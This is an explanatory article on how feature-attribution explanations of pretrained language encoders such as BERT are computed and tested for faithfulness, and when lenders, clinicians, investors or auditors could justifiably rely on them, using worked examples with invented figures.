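# What evidence would justify relying on explanations of pretrained language encoders in high-stakes decisions

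## What is being explained, and what does it mean to rely on the explanation?

A pretrained language encoder is a neural network that turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A small network added on top uses them to predict a label, such as good or bad news for a company, or a high or low risk of readmission to hospital. The best-known encoders are BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, and RoBERTa, which followed in 2019. A classifier built on one of these contains more than a hundred million adjustable numbers, so nobody can check its working by hand. Explanation methods instead mark the words in the text that supposedly produced the label. A lender, investor, clinician or auditor may then want to act on the marks as well as the label. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the marks show, and different users need them to show different things.

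### How an encoder classifies a text

Suppose an investment firm wants to sort news headlines by whether they are positive, neutral or negative for a company, and this invented one arrives:

> Varno profit rises 12%, beating forecasts

The task is standard. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained four encoders on a public collection of financial headlines with the same three labels.

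A tokenizer cuts the headline into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It would probably split an unusual name like Varno into pieces. The tokenizer also places a special summary token in front of the text. Each token then receives a vector, 768 numbers long in the standard version of BERT, and the vectors pass through 12 layers of computation. In every layer, the network recalculates each token's vector by blending information from all the tokens in the text, to its left and right, in proportions called attention weights. By the last layer, the vector for "rises" can reflect that profit rose, rather than debt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the summary token's final vector as representing the whole text.

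The added network can be very small. In *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026) it is a single linear layer, which multiplies the summary vector *h* by a grid of weights *W* and adds constants *b*. The result, *z* = *Wh* + *b*, is one score per label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

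If the scores for the Varno headline were 4.0 for positive, 1.0 for neutral and −0.5 for negative, the probabilities would be 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, and the program would print "positive".

All these weights come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, developers hide about 15% of the tokens in a very large body of text and adjust the network until it predicts the hidden ones from the words on both sides. The standard BERT has 110 million weights, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026); RoBERTa keeps the same design, but its developers trained it for longer on roughly ten times as much text. In the second round, fine-tuning, someone attaches the small network and trains the whole on labelled examples of a particular task, often in only three or four passes. The encoder starts this round with its pretrained weights, but the small network starts with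 random ones determined by the random seed, so two people who follow the same procedure with different seeds can end up with slightly different classifiers.

Input length and model accuracy both limit explanations in practice. *Beyond Token Limits* (2025) notes that BERT-type models accept at most 510 tokens of text plus two special tokens. Software usually cuts off the rest, so a sentence on page four of a medical record may have had no effect on the label, and no explanation of the label can mention it. Zafar and colleagues' encoders labeled 82% to 85% of the financial headlines correctly, so about one in six got the wrong label.

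### Where encoders are still in use

Since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, most public attention has gone to decoders, the models behind chatbots, which produce text one token at a time from the tokens before it. A user can ask a decoder for a label in plain words, without training it first. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) credits this simple interface and the models' general abilities with making decoders the most accessible choice in research and applications.

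Companies are also moving from encoders to decoders. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), written at the finance and personnel software company Workday, reports that many organisations are replacing BERT and RoBERTa with decoders for better accuracy and flexibility, particularly where labelled examples are few. Text classifiers on enterprise platforms support risk screening, policy compliance, case triage and the routing of support tickets.

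For tasks with a fixed list of labels, though, the case for switching is often weak. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted for a label. On news topics, RoBERTa reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure that here gives every class equal weight) of 94.6, against 91.4 for the best prompted model. On sentences from film reviews, BERT and Claude tied at 94.4, and on full-length reviews Claude led RoBERTa by 96.5 to 94.8. A million news-topic classifications cost about $6 to $10 with an encoder and $276 to $1,272 with a prompted model. Stronger decoders have appeared since, so these scores may already overstate how well encoders compare on accuracy, but the large cost gap is harder to close. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) made a more controlled comparison, using the same training recipe for both designs,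 and found that an encoder of 400 million parameters beat a decoder of one billion on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another.

A firm can also keep an encoder on its own machines and store the exact version that made a decision. Valdes Gonzalez values this for audits in general. It matters even more for explanations, because if someone disputes a decision a year later, nobody can recompute the explanation without the original model.

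Download counts suggest that many encoders are still in use. In an October 2025 community article on the 50 most downloaded publishers at Hugging Face (2025), a site where developers share models, text encoders accounted for more than 45% of downloads and decoders for 9.5%. Popular models included one for the sentiment of financial news and a version of BERT for clinical text. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *BERT community* page showed 41.8 million downloads for the basic English BERT alone. The analyst firm theCUBE Research found in August 2026 that no model published that year had reached the top 25, and that downloads went mostly to small, older models already built into production systems. Download counts are a crude measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, and decoders that companies rent through private interfaces aren't counted.

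### What an explanation looks like

Most explanations of a prediction like Varno's are feature attributions, which give each token a number for its importance to that one prediction. Zhang and colleagues compute theirs by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the probability of the predicted label falls; other methods work from the network's internal numbers. With invented figures, the deletion method might yield:

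| Word | Varno | profit | rises | 12% | beating | forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability of "positive" | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The investor would probably never see this table. A typical screen would show "positive, 94%" above the headline, with "rises" in dark green, "beating" in a lighter green and the other words plain. Zafar et al. and Zhang et al. both note that interfaces commonly show only the few strongest words.

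Green shading has no meaning until someone interprets it. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) divides every explanation into evidence, which is objective information drawn from the model, and an interpretation, which is a hypothesis about the evidence's role in the model's computation. The figure 0.38 is evidence, and "The headline came out positive because profit rose" is an interpretation of it. This interpretation goes well beyond the figure, since the same classifier might give "rises" the same weight in a headline about rising losses.

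Researchers judge explanations by several properties, of which three matter most here. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing it is to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Stability is how little it changes in response to things that should not matter, such as a typing error in the headline or a different random seed for the training run. An explanation can do well on one property and fail on the others. For example, a program that always shades the longest word would be almost perfectly stable, but its output would have no connection with the model.

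Attention weights are a well-known example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Researchers widely took a large weight on a token to mean that the token was important to the output, a natural reading that the word "attention" encourages. Rizzo and colleagues conclude that later experiments disproved this reading and that the role of attention in explanation, if any, remains unclear. They worry that in such cases a convincing display can lead a user to believe in a rationale that the model does not follow.

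Their example of a classifier that identified huskies by the snow in the photographs shows the reverse. An explanation that highlights the snow is faithful, but a dog breeder would not accept snow as a reason for the classification. For the Varno headline, the equivalent would be heavy shading on "Varno" in a model whose training examples about that company happened to be mostly good news. A careful investor should want this explanation most, because it exposes a fault. A firm that chose its explanation method by asking staff which display they found most convincing could easily reject a method that produced it.

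### Four claims that a user may rest on an explanation

When the screen shades "rises" and "beating", users can take the shading as support for quite different claims.

| Claim | Who needs it |
|---|---|
| These words drove this model's output. | A model auditor who checks whether a classifier depends on improper cues |
| Changing them would change the output. | A loan applicant who wants to turn a refusal into an approval |
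| They are good reasons in the case at hand. | A clinician who must decide whether to treat this patient as the label suggests |
| Another equally good model would give the same reasons. | A banking supervisor who reviews the reasons a lender gives for its decisions |

The auditor's claim is about one model, and a faithful explanation is enough to support it. The claim can be true even if the model is very bad, and the purpose of the audit is to find out whether it is bad.

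A loan applicant needs to know which changes would alter the decision, which is different from knowing which words drove the output. In the invented example, deleting "rises" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.94 to 0.56, and deleting "beating" lowers it to 0.70. Both words drove the output, but deleting either one alone leaves the investor with the same label. The kind of change matters too, since replacing "rises" with "falls" may have a different result from deleting it. A loan application also describes facts, which do not change when the wording does. Suppose a lender's encoder processes a written account of a business, and the explanation highlights "seasonal". Deleting that word might raise the score without making the income any steadier. The applicant needs evidence about changes that a person can honestly make, and a deletion test on single words does not provide it.

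A clinician needs to know whether the reason an explanation highlights is medically sound. If an encoder labels a discharge note as high-risk and the explanation highlights "lives alone", even perfect faithfulness would establish only that the phrase affected the label. Whether living alone raises this patient's risk is a medical question that has to be answered with medical evidence and knowledge of the patient. An unfaithful explanation could even highlight a sound reason, though only by luck. Rizzo and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining a model from explaining the data and the world behind the data.

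The supervisor's concern arises from the random seed used in training. Zafar and colleagues point out that two users examining the same text may get different important words, depending on which of two equally accurate models they consulted, and their experiments found that this happens. They ask how far a user could then act on such an explanation, for example by investing in a financial product. Each explanation might be entirely faithful to its own model, so an auditor of either model would have no objection. But a supervisor might object if a lender gave "seasonal" as its reason for a refusal and a retrained copy of the classifier would have produced "recently founded".

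### Trust, reliance and justification

Reliance is an action, unlike trust, which is an attitude. In an example from *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a physician relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions. She might do that with very little trust, because hospital policy requires it, and she might trust a tool she never uses. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) instead reserves "reliance" for objects to which people attribute no intentions, such as a stool that has to bear someone's weight. Its analysis of when trust is warranted is still the best starting point for deciding when to act on an explanation.

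On their account, a person trusts a model when she believes it can meet a particular contract and accepts that she will be worse off if it fails. A contract is any behaviour she counts on, such as correct labels for a certain kind of text or equal treatment of different groups. A loan officer, for example, trusts a credit score only if a wrong score would hurt her and she knows the score could be wrong. The contract must be explicit, because a model can meet one and violate another. Each of the four claims about an explanation can serve as a contract, but evidence that one holds does not show that the others do.

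A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and a user's trust is warranted if that capability causes the trust. If the trust came from an attractive interface, it would stay the same when someone made the model worse without the user knowing. Jacovi and Miller count such trust as unwarranted even when the model happens to be good. They propose testing for this by measuring trust before and after damaging or improving the model. The same design can be applied to explanations. An experimenter could replace the real attribution for the Varno headline with random shading, and if investors remained just as confident, their confidence never depended on the attribution being faithful.

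Jacovi and Miller describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust arises when a user understands the model's true reasoning and finds that it matches her own beliefs about how to make such decisions, for instance that the number of commas in a text should make no difference. Extrinsic trust comes from performance under evaluation, much as patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Explanations serve intrinsic trust, but only if they are faithful and the user knows enough about the subject to judge the reasoning. A layperson gains little from even a faithful explanation of a medical classifier. Nobody can tell whether green shading is faithful just by looking at it, so trust in the explanation method itself has to be extrinsic, based on tests of the method with similar models and texts.

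The practical aim is appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Too much trust in a model leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Jacovi and Miller show how an explanation could help with a classifier that is no better than chance overall but does well on some groups of cases. If the explanation identifies those groups, the user can follow the model there and ignore it elsewhere, even though its accuracy has not changed. An investor using the headline classifier needs similar help to identify the one label in six that is wrong.

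A user is justified in acting on an explanation, then, if she knows which claim she needs, tests on comparable models and texts support that claim, and she would stop acting on it if the tests came out badly. Meeting this standard justifies the decision to rely on the explanation but doesn't guarantee a good result in any single case. An investor may have sound evidence that "rises" and "beating" drove the label and still lose money on Varno shares.

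## How are the explanations computed?

Attribution methods differ in how much access to the model they need. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP alter the text and record how the output changes, so they work on any classifier that returns probabilities, even one that a lender rents from a supplier and cannot inspect. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation use values from inside the network, so they require access to the model itself.

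The time needed to compute an explanation depends on how often the network has to run. A forward pass turns a text's tokens into probabilities. A backward pass works through the same calculation in reverse to find how each internal number affects the output. One forward pass of BERT takes roughly a fiftieth of a second on a data-centre processor, judging by timings in Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*.

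| Method | Access to the model | Passes for a text of *L* tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Output probabilities | *L* + 1 forward |
| LIME | Output probabilities | One forward per altered text, often 1,000 |
| KernelSHAP | Output probabilities | One forward per altered text, often 200 to 2,000 |
| Gradient saliency | Weights and gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad | Weights and gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward per noisy copy, often 50 |
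| Integrated gradients | Weights and gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward per step, often 100 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Weights, and a rule for each type of layer | 1 forward, 1 backward |

In the formulas below, *x* is the text and *f*(*x*) is the model's probability for the label in question. Some programs use the raw score *z* instead, which can change the result.

### Removing one word at a time

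Occlusion, or leave-one-out, is the deletion method behind the earlier table of scores for the Varno headline. The score of token *i* is

*A*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without token *i*)

In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) replace the word being scored with a mask token, the placeholder for hidden words in pretraining, instead of deleting it. The calculation is deterministic, and anyone can check a score with one extra pass through the model.

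Occlusion can underrate words that overlap in meaning. If either of two words is enough to make a headline look positive, removing one changes little because the other remains. Both get low scores, even if removing them together would change the label.

### Sharing credit among overlapping words

Shapley values handle overlap by testing each word in the company of every possible set of the others. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. If *f*(*s*) is the probability when only the tokens in the set *s* remain, the value of token *i* is

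*φ*ᵢ = Σₛ [ |*s*|! (*L* − |*s*| − 1)! / *L*! ] × [ *f*(*s* + *i*) − *f*(*s*) ]

where the sum covers every set *s* that leaves out *i*, and |*s*| is the number of tokens in it. In plainer terms, start with an empty text, add the words back in some order, and note how much the probability rises when word *i* arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders.

A three-word headline, "Varno profit rises", is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose the model gives these invented probabilities when mask tokens stand in for the missing words:

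| Words that remain | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.20 |
| Varno | 0.40 |
| profit | 0.70 |
| rises | 0.80 |
| Varno, profit | 0.86 |
| Varno, rises | 0.90 |
| profit, rises | 0.82 |
| Varno, profit, rises | 0.94 |

Occlusion uses only the last four rows. The company's name, "Varno", gets the highest score, 0.94 − 0.82 = 0.12, followed by "rises" with 0.94 − 0.86 = 0.08 and "profit" with 0.94 − 0.90 = 0.04.

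The Shapley calculation uses all eight rows. Each line below shows how much each word adds when the words arrive in the order on the left:

| Order of arrival | Varno | profit | rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varno, profit, rises | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Varno, rises, profit | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| profit, Varno, rises | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| profit, rises, Varno | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| rises, Varno, profit | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
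| rises, profit, Varno | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.15** | **0.26** | **0.33** |

Now "rises" ranks first and "Varno" last. Both calculations are correct. "Profit" and "rises" largely duplicate each other in this model, so removing only one of them changes the output little, and both get low occlusion scores. Shapley values also include what each word adds when the other is absent. Occlusion is the right method for finding out what a single edit would do to this headline. Dividing up the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.94 requires Shapley values, which always add up to that difference (here 0.74). The occlusion scores add up to only 0.24.

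The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as texts get longer, because a text of *L* tokens has 2ᴸ subsets. A 30-token text has more than a billion subsets, and running BERT on all of them would take about eight months at 0.02 seconds each.

### Estimating the scores from a sample

LIME and KernelSHAP avoid this by running the model on a random sample of altered texts and fitting a simple additive formula to the results. LIME chooses the weights *w* that minimise

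Σₖ π(*s*ₖ) × [ *f*(*s*ₖ) − *w*₀ − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*s*ₖᵢ ]² + Ω(*w*)

Here *s*ₖᵢ is 1 if altered text *k* keeps token *i* and 0 if not. The factor π gives more influence to altered texts that stay close to the original, and the penalty Ω keeps the number of highlighted words small. A word's score *w*ᵢ is roughly the difference its presence makes among texts similar to the original, so it depends on how the programmer defined similarity.

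KernelSHAP fits almost the same formula, but its weighting makes the result approach the Shapley values. As Yang and colleagues set it out for text, the program draws sets of tokens with probability proportional to

(*L* − 1) / [ C(*L*, |*s*|) × |*s*| × (*L* − |*s*|) ]

where C(*L*, |*s*|) is the number of sets of that size. This favours altered texts that keep nearly all the words or hardly any. The program then finds the *φ* that minimise Σₖ [ *f*(*s*ₖ) − *f*(∅) − Σᵢ *φ*ᵢ*s*ₖᵢ ]², where ∅ is the text with every word removed, on condition that the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(∅).

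With three words, all six partial texts have equal weight, and the fit returns exactly 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33. But these scores predict some of the model's outputs badly. For a text that keeps only "rises", they give 0.20 + 0.33 = 0.53, whereas the model gave 0.80. More samples would not fix this, because one number per word cannot represent the overlap between "profit" and "rises".

### Using the network's gradients

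Gradient methods leave the words in place. They start from the vector *e*ᵢ that each token receives before the first layer, its embedding, and measure how fast the output changes as the numbers in it change:

*g*ᵢ = ∂*f* / ∂*e*ᵢ

In gradient saliency, a large gradient means that the model is sensitive to a tiny shift in a word's vector. But no other real word is a tiny shift away from a word such as "rises", so a large gradient doesn't establish that swapping the word would change the label.

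Gradients also shrink when the predicted probability is close to 1. The slope of a softmax probability *p* with respect to its own raw score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only 0.056 at the Varno headline's 0.94. A word that raised the probability a large part of the way to 0.94 may therefore have a small gradient.

SmoothGrad deals with a different problem, which is that gradients can jump about between almost identical inputs. It averages the gradient over *n* copies of the embeddings, each with random noise *ε*ₖ added:

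(1/*n*) Σₖ ∂*f*(*e* + *ε*ₖ) / ∂*e*ᵢ

The result is the model's average sensitivity in a small neighbourhood of the text. The user has to choose how much noise to add, and different noise gives slightly different scores.

Integrated gradients follow the output along the whole route from an uninformative baseline *b* to the real text. For number *j* in the embedding of token *i*, the attribution is

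(*e*ᵢⱼ − *b*ᵢⱼ) × (1/*m*) Σ_c ∂*f* / ∂*e*ᵢⱼ, with the gradient taken at *b* + (*c*/*m*)(*e* − *b*)

where *c* runs from 1 to *m*. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) use a row of mask tokens as the baseline and take 100 steps. With enough steps, the attributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), so each is a share of the difference between the real text and the baseline. This property, completeness, is the one that Shapley values have too. But most points on the route correspond to no text at all, since they are blends of a word's vector and a mask token's.

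All these methods produce 768 numbers per token, and the screen needs one. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, take the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squares. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues multiply each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and add up the products, which keeps the sign and so separates words that favour a label from words that count against it. An invented example with two numbers per token shows what is at stake:

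| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| profit | (2, 1) | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.50 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 |
| rises | (1, 2) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.60 |

Using the same gradients from the same model, "profit" ranks first by length and "rises" ranks first by the sum of products. The length measures sensitivity in any direction. The sum of products estimates how far the word's own vector pushes the output up or down, assuming the network is linear. Ferrando and colleagues compute gradient × input and integrated gradients with two reductions each, the length and a mean. For integrated gradients, only the plain signed sum preserves completeness. Lengths are never negative and do not add up to the change in the output.

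### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation begins with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides those shares again, until it reaches the tokens. If unit *i* sends the amount *z*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ to unit *j* above it, its relevance is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ ( *z*ᵢⱼ / Σₕ *z*ₕⱼ ) × *R*ⱼ

A unit with relevance 0.9 that received 2 from one unit and 1 from another would pass 0.6 back to the first and 0.3 to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for the part assigned to constants in the network. A token's final score is the share of the output that this rule assigns to it.

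The rule suits layers that add up weighted inputs, but BERT's attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the text. Wu and Ong replace these layers with a linear approximation. They also ignore the slopes of the activation functions, which assumes that these functions always rise, and they acknowledge that BERT's does not quite do so. Other authors use different rules and get different shares. Because the rule depends on a network's internal structure, two networks that give identical outputs for every input can receive different scores, which cannot happen with gradients of the output.

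### What stands in for a missing word

Every method that removes a word must put something in its place, even if only a gap. Yang and colleagues use the padding token that normally fills up short texts, and Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues use the mask token. Neither choice is neutral, because the replacement affects the score. Suppose someone replaces "Varno" in the three-word headline with the name of an unfamiliar company, and the probability falls only to 0.91. The occlusion score of "Varno" drops from 0.12 to 0.03, moving it from first place to last. The mask token measures the effect of having a company name there at all, while a substitute name measures the effect of naming this particular company. An auditor who suspects that the model favours certain firms would therefore need the substitute name.

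Integrated gradients also depend on a choice, that of the baseline input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list common options, including a vector of zeros, the average input, a random training example and a paraphrase of the sentence. They argue that every attribution depends on such choices and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Someone who sees only green shading on a screen can't tell which choices were made.

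### Running the same method twice

KernelSHAP draws its altered texts at random, so a second run on the same model and headline can produce different scores. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on a fine-tuned BERT with 500 restaurant reviews, using five random seeds for the sampling:

| Altered texts per review | Seconds per review | Words shared by two top-five lists | Rank correlation between runs |
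|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 2,000 | 33.4 | 2.5 | 0.37 |
| 8,000 | 123.3 | 3.7 | 0.63 |

At 200 samples, two runs typically agreed on only one of the five most important words. Agreement was already much worse for texts of 20 tokens than for very short ones, because longer texts have more combinations of words and a random sample misses more of the important ones. To fix this, Yang and colleagues trained a second BERT to predict carefully computed Shapley values. It runs in less than 50 milliseconds and always gives the same values for the same text, but the user then has to trust one network to explain another.

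*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of such variation, and it uses tables of data about people instead of text. A missing entry, such as an applicant's savings, takes its value from a sample of other people's records, called the background. The researchers kept the trained model and the applicant fixed, drew five backgrounds of 100 records each, and compared all ten pairs of the resulting explanations. They measured the distance between the scores, the overlap between the top three features, the similarity of the full rankings (with extra weight on the top places), and whether the top feature changed.

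For a transformer trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about serious late payment, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs. The five runs did not all agree on a leading feature for 67.7% of the 9,000 people in the test. Many features in this dataset have similar, small scores, so a slight change can reorder them. On the smaller German Credit dataset, the leading feature differed in only 4.4% of pairs. Almost none of the numerical distances on either dataset exceeded the researchers' reference level for random variation, so a bank that monitored only the distances would have missed these disagreements.

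Explanations could be unstable even when the model was confident. It rated one German applicant a bad risk with probability 0.94, yet no feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs. Larger backgrounds helped. In the late-payment data, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 records reduced the share of pairs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%. Summarising the background as a few typical records made the runs agree much better, but on that dataset the resulting top three usually differed from the top three computed with all the training records.

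These percentages do not carry over directly to encoders. A text explainer with a fixed padding token has no background to redraw, so its runs differ only in which words they remove. Hwang and colleagues could not fully separate the two sources of variation. But the late-payment data has only ten features, few enough for the program to try every combination, so the background probably accounts for most of the variation there. The model did not change between runs in either study, so a lender could estimate this instability by running the explanation several times before giving an applicant a reason. Retraining the model is a separate source of variation.

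### Running different methods on the same model

Explanation methods disagree because they measure different things, so more computation cannot remove the disagreement. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues applied five methods to one encoder, DeBERTa-v3, and compared the 20 highest-scoring tokens from each. The mean Jaccard similarity was 0.27, or about eight or nine shared tokens out of 20. SHAP and LIME agreed most on an abstract about a blood-pressure drug (0.53), while LIME and occlusion shared almost no tokens on an abstract about jaw inflammation (0.04).

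Sarpong and Commey conclude that explanation methods agree more where the model classifies more accurately, but they compared explanations for only one abstract in each of five categories, so that pattern could easily be chance. The evidence that methods disagree is stronger. Sarpong and Commey cite a larger comparison by Krishna and colleagues, which covered six methods and four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

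Even if the methods agreed, that would be weak evidence that their explanations were right. All five methods picked out "metastatic" in an abstract about melanoma, as a doctor would expect. But "flap" was the only word they all chose in an abstract about speech surgery in children, which the model correctly placed under nervous-system diseases.

A user with a specific question can judge between conflicting attributions. If the question is what happens when one word is removed, occlusion with a suitable replacement answers it, and a method that ranks the words differently is wrong for that purpose. Sarpong and Commey hold that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each is correct by its own definition. That is true when the attributions have no stated purpose.

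### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights can be used as explanations without extra computation, because the network already produces them in every forward pass. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this use by showing that, for a range of tasks, very different attention weights could produce practically the same prediction. They argued that the original weights cannot be the reason for a prediction if the model would have reached the same label while attending to other words.

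Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected, according to *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. They also pointed out that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time while freezing the rest of the network, which does not show that training would ever produce a model with such weights.

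Most of those experiments used older networks with a single layer of attention. BERT has 144 sets of attention weights, and above the first layer they apply to vectors that already mix several words. Attention rollout is meant to trace this mixing back to the original tokens. It averages each layer's matrix of attention weights *A* with the identity matrix *I*, to account for the part of each vector that bypasses attention, then multiplies the resulting matrices ½*A* + ½*I* together.

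Han, Lee and Lee (2025) found in *Contrast-CAT* that raw attention and rollout on BERT ranked the words in the same order whichever label was being explained, with a correlation of 1.00 on all four datasets. The weights are the same for every label, so they cannot show why a headline was classified as positive instead of negative. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, *α*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*α*ᵢ, makes the score depend on the label. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues include this version among their five methods.

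Han and colleagues still describe the dispute as open, as does *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), which adds that attention displays remain relevant in work on biomedical texts. In practice, though, the two sides have moved close together. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat attention patterns as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the model and observing the result. *Explainable Statute Prediction* defends attention as a partial view into the model, but it also runs a test that uses attention weights only to select sentences. The test deletes the sentences with the highest weights, and the evidence comes from whether the prediction changes.

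## How is faithfulness tested, and do the tests measure it?

The usual test of faithfulness is to remove the words that an explanation highlights and run the classifier again. If the model relied on those words, its output should change more than when other words are removed. Nobody has to judge which words ought to matter, so the test can detect an explanation that looks convincing but is wrong. However, the experimenter has to decide how many words to remove, what to replace them with and how to measure the change, and these decisions can determine which explanation scores best.

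### Removal scores for one headline

Jay DeYoung and colleagues set out two widely used scores for text classifiers in 2020. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the label's probability when the highlighted words *R* are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain:

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*R* alone)

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and, despite its name, a low sufficiency score. Sufficiency measures how far the label's predicted probability falls when the model sees only the highlighted words, so a small fall means those words are enough to support the label.

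Both scores depend on how many words count as highlighted. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, avoids a single cut-off. As Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define it, the program removes the *N* words one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the fall over all the steps:

AOPC = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [ *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top *i* words) ]

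An insertion score instead starts from an empty text, restores the words in order of rank and averages the probability. A simpler measure is the share of words the program has to remove before the label changes.

The three-word headline "Varno profit rises" is short enough to calculate all of these. Shapley values ranked its words "rises", "profit", "Varno", and occlusion ranked them "Varno", "rises", "profit". With the same invented probabilities as before, and assuming that the label changes once the probability of "positive" falls below 0.5, the scores are:

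| Score | Shapley order | Occlusion order | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top word | 0.08 | 0.12 | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness, top two words | 0.54 | 0.24 | Higher |
| Sufficiency, top word | 0.14 | 0.54 | Lower |
| Sufficiency, top two words | 0.12 | 0.04 | Lower |
| AOPC | 0.45 | 0.37 | Higher |
| Insertion score | 0.85 | 0.75 | Higher |
| Share removed before the label changes | 67% | 100% | Lower |

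Occlusion necessarily does better when the test removes one word, because it ranks words by the effect of removing each one alone. The Shapley order does better when the test removes two words, because it removes the overlapping words "profit" and "rises" together. Occlusion also does better when the test keeps only the top two words. Someone who chose the number of words after seeing these results could call either explanation more faithful.

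The bottom row also shows why a test needs a random comparison. If the words were removed in random order, 89% of them would have to be removed on average. The Shapley order does better than that and the occlusion order does not, but a reader could not tell this from the 67% figure alone.

Papers use metric names inconsistently, which makes results easy to misread. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency but counts label changes rather than measuring drops in probability. In one line of work, "infidelity" is the share of tokens removed before the label changes, and in another it is a squared prediction error.

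### Results for four encoders in 2021

Zafar and colleagues measured the share of tokens removed before the label changed, replacing each removed token with an "unknown word" token. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and their smaller, faster versions, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, on four tasks. Three were to classify the sentiment of financial headlines (22 words on average), single sentences from film reviews (SST2, 19 words) and whole film reviews (IMDB, 227 words). The fourth was to identify a person's profession from a short biography (61 words). They compared gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP with random scores on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

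For BERT, the average shares were as follows. Lower is better.

| Attribution | Financial headlines | SST2 | IMDB | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 68% | 50% | 46% | 28% |
| SmoothGrad | 68% | 46% | 45% | 27% |
| Integrated gradients | 68% | 38% | 39% | 24% |
| KernelSHAP | 60% | 22% | 10% | 15% |
| Random scores | 72% | 61% | 58% | 51% |

Every method beat random scores, but on financial headlines the advantage was slight. Changing BERT's label required removing 60% of the words, against 72% with random scores, or about 13 words against 16 in a 22-word headline. If an investor's screen highlights two or three words, removing them would therefore usually leave BERT's label unchanged. The gap was wider for DistilRoBERTa, at 43% against 70%.

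One possible reason for the poor result is that many of these headlines are neutral. A headline without its informative words contains little to suggest good or bad news, so the model may still label a neutral headline neutral after almost any removal. If so, the score depends as much on the mix of labels as on the explanations, and an evaluator should report it separately for each label.

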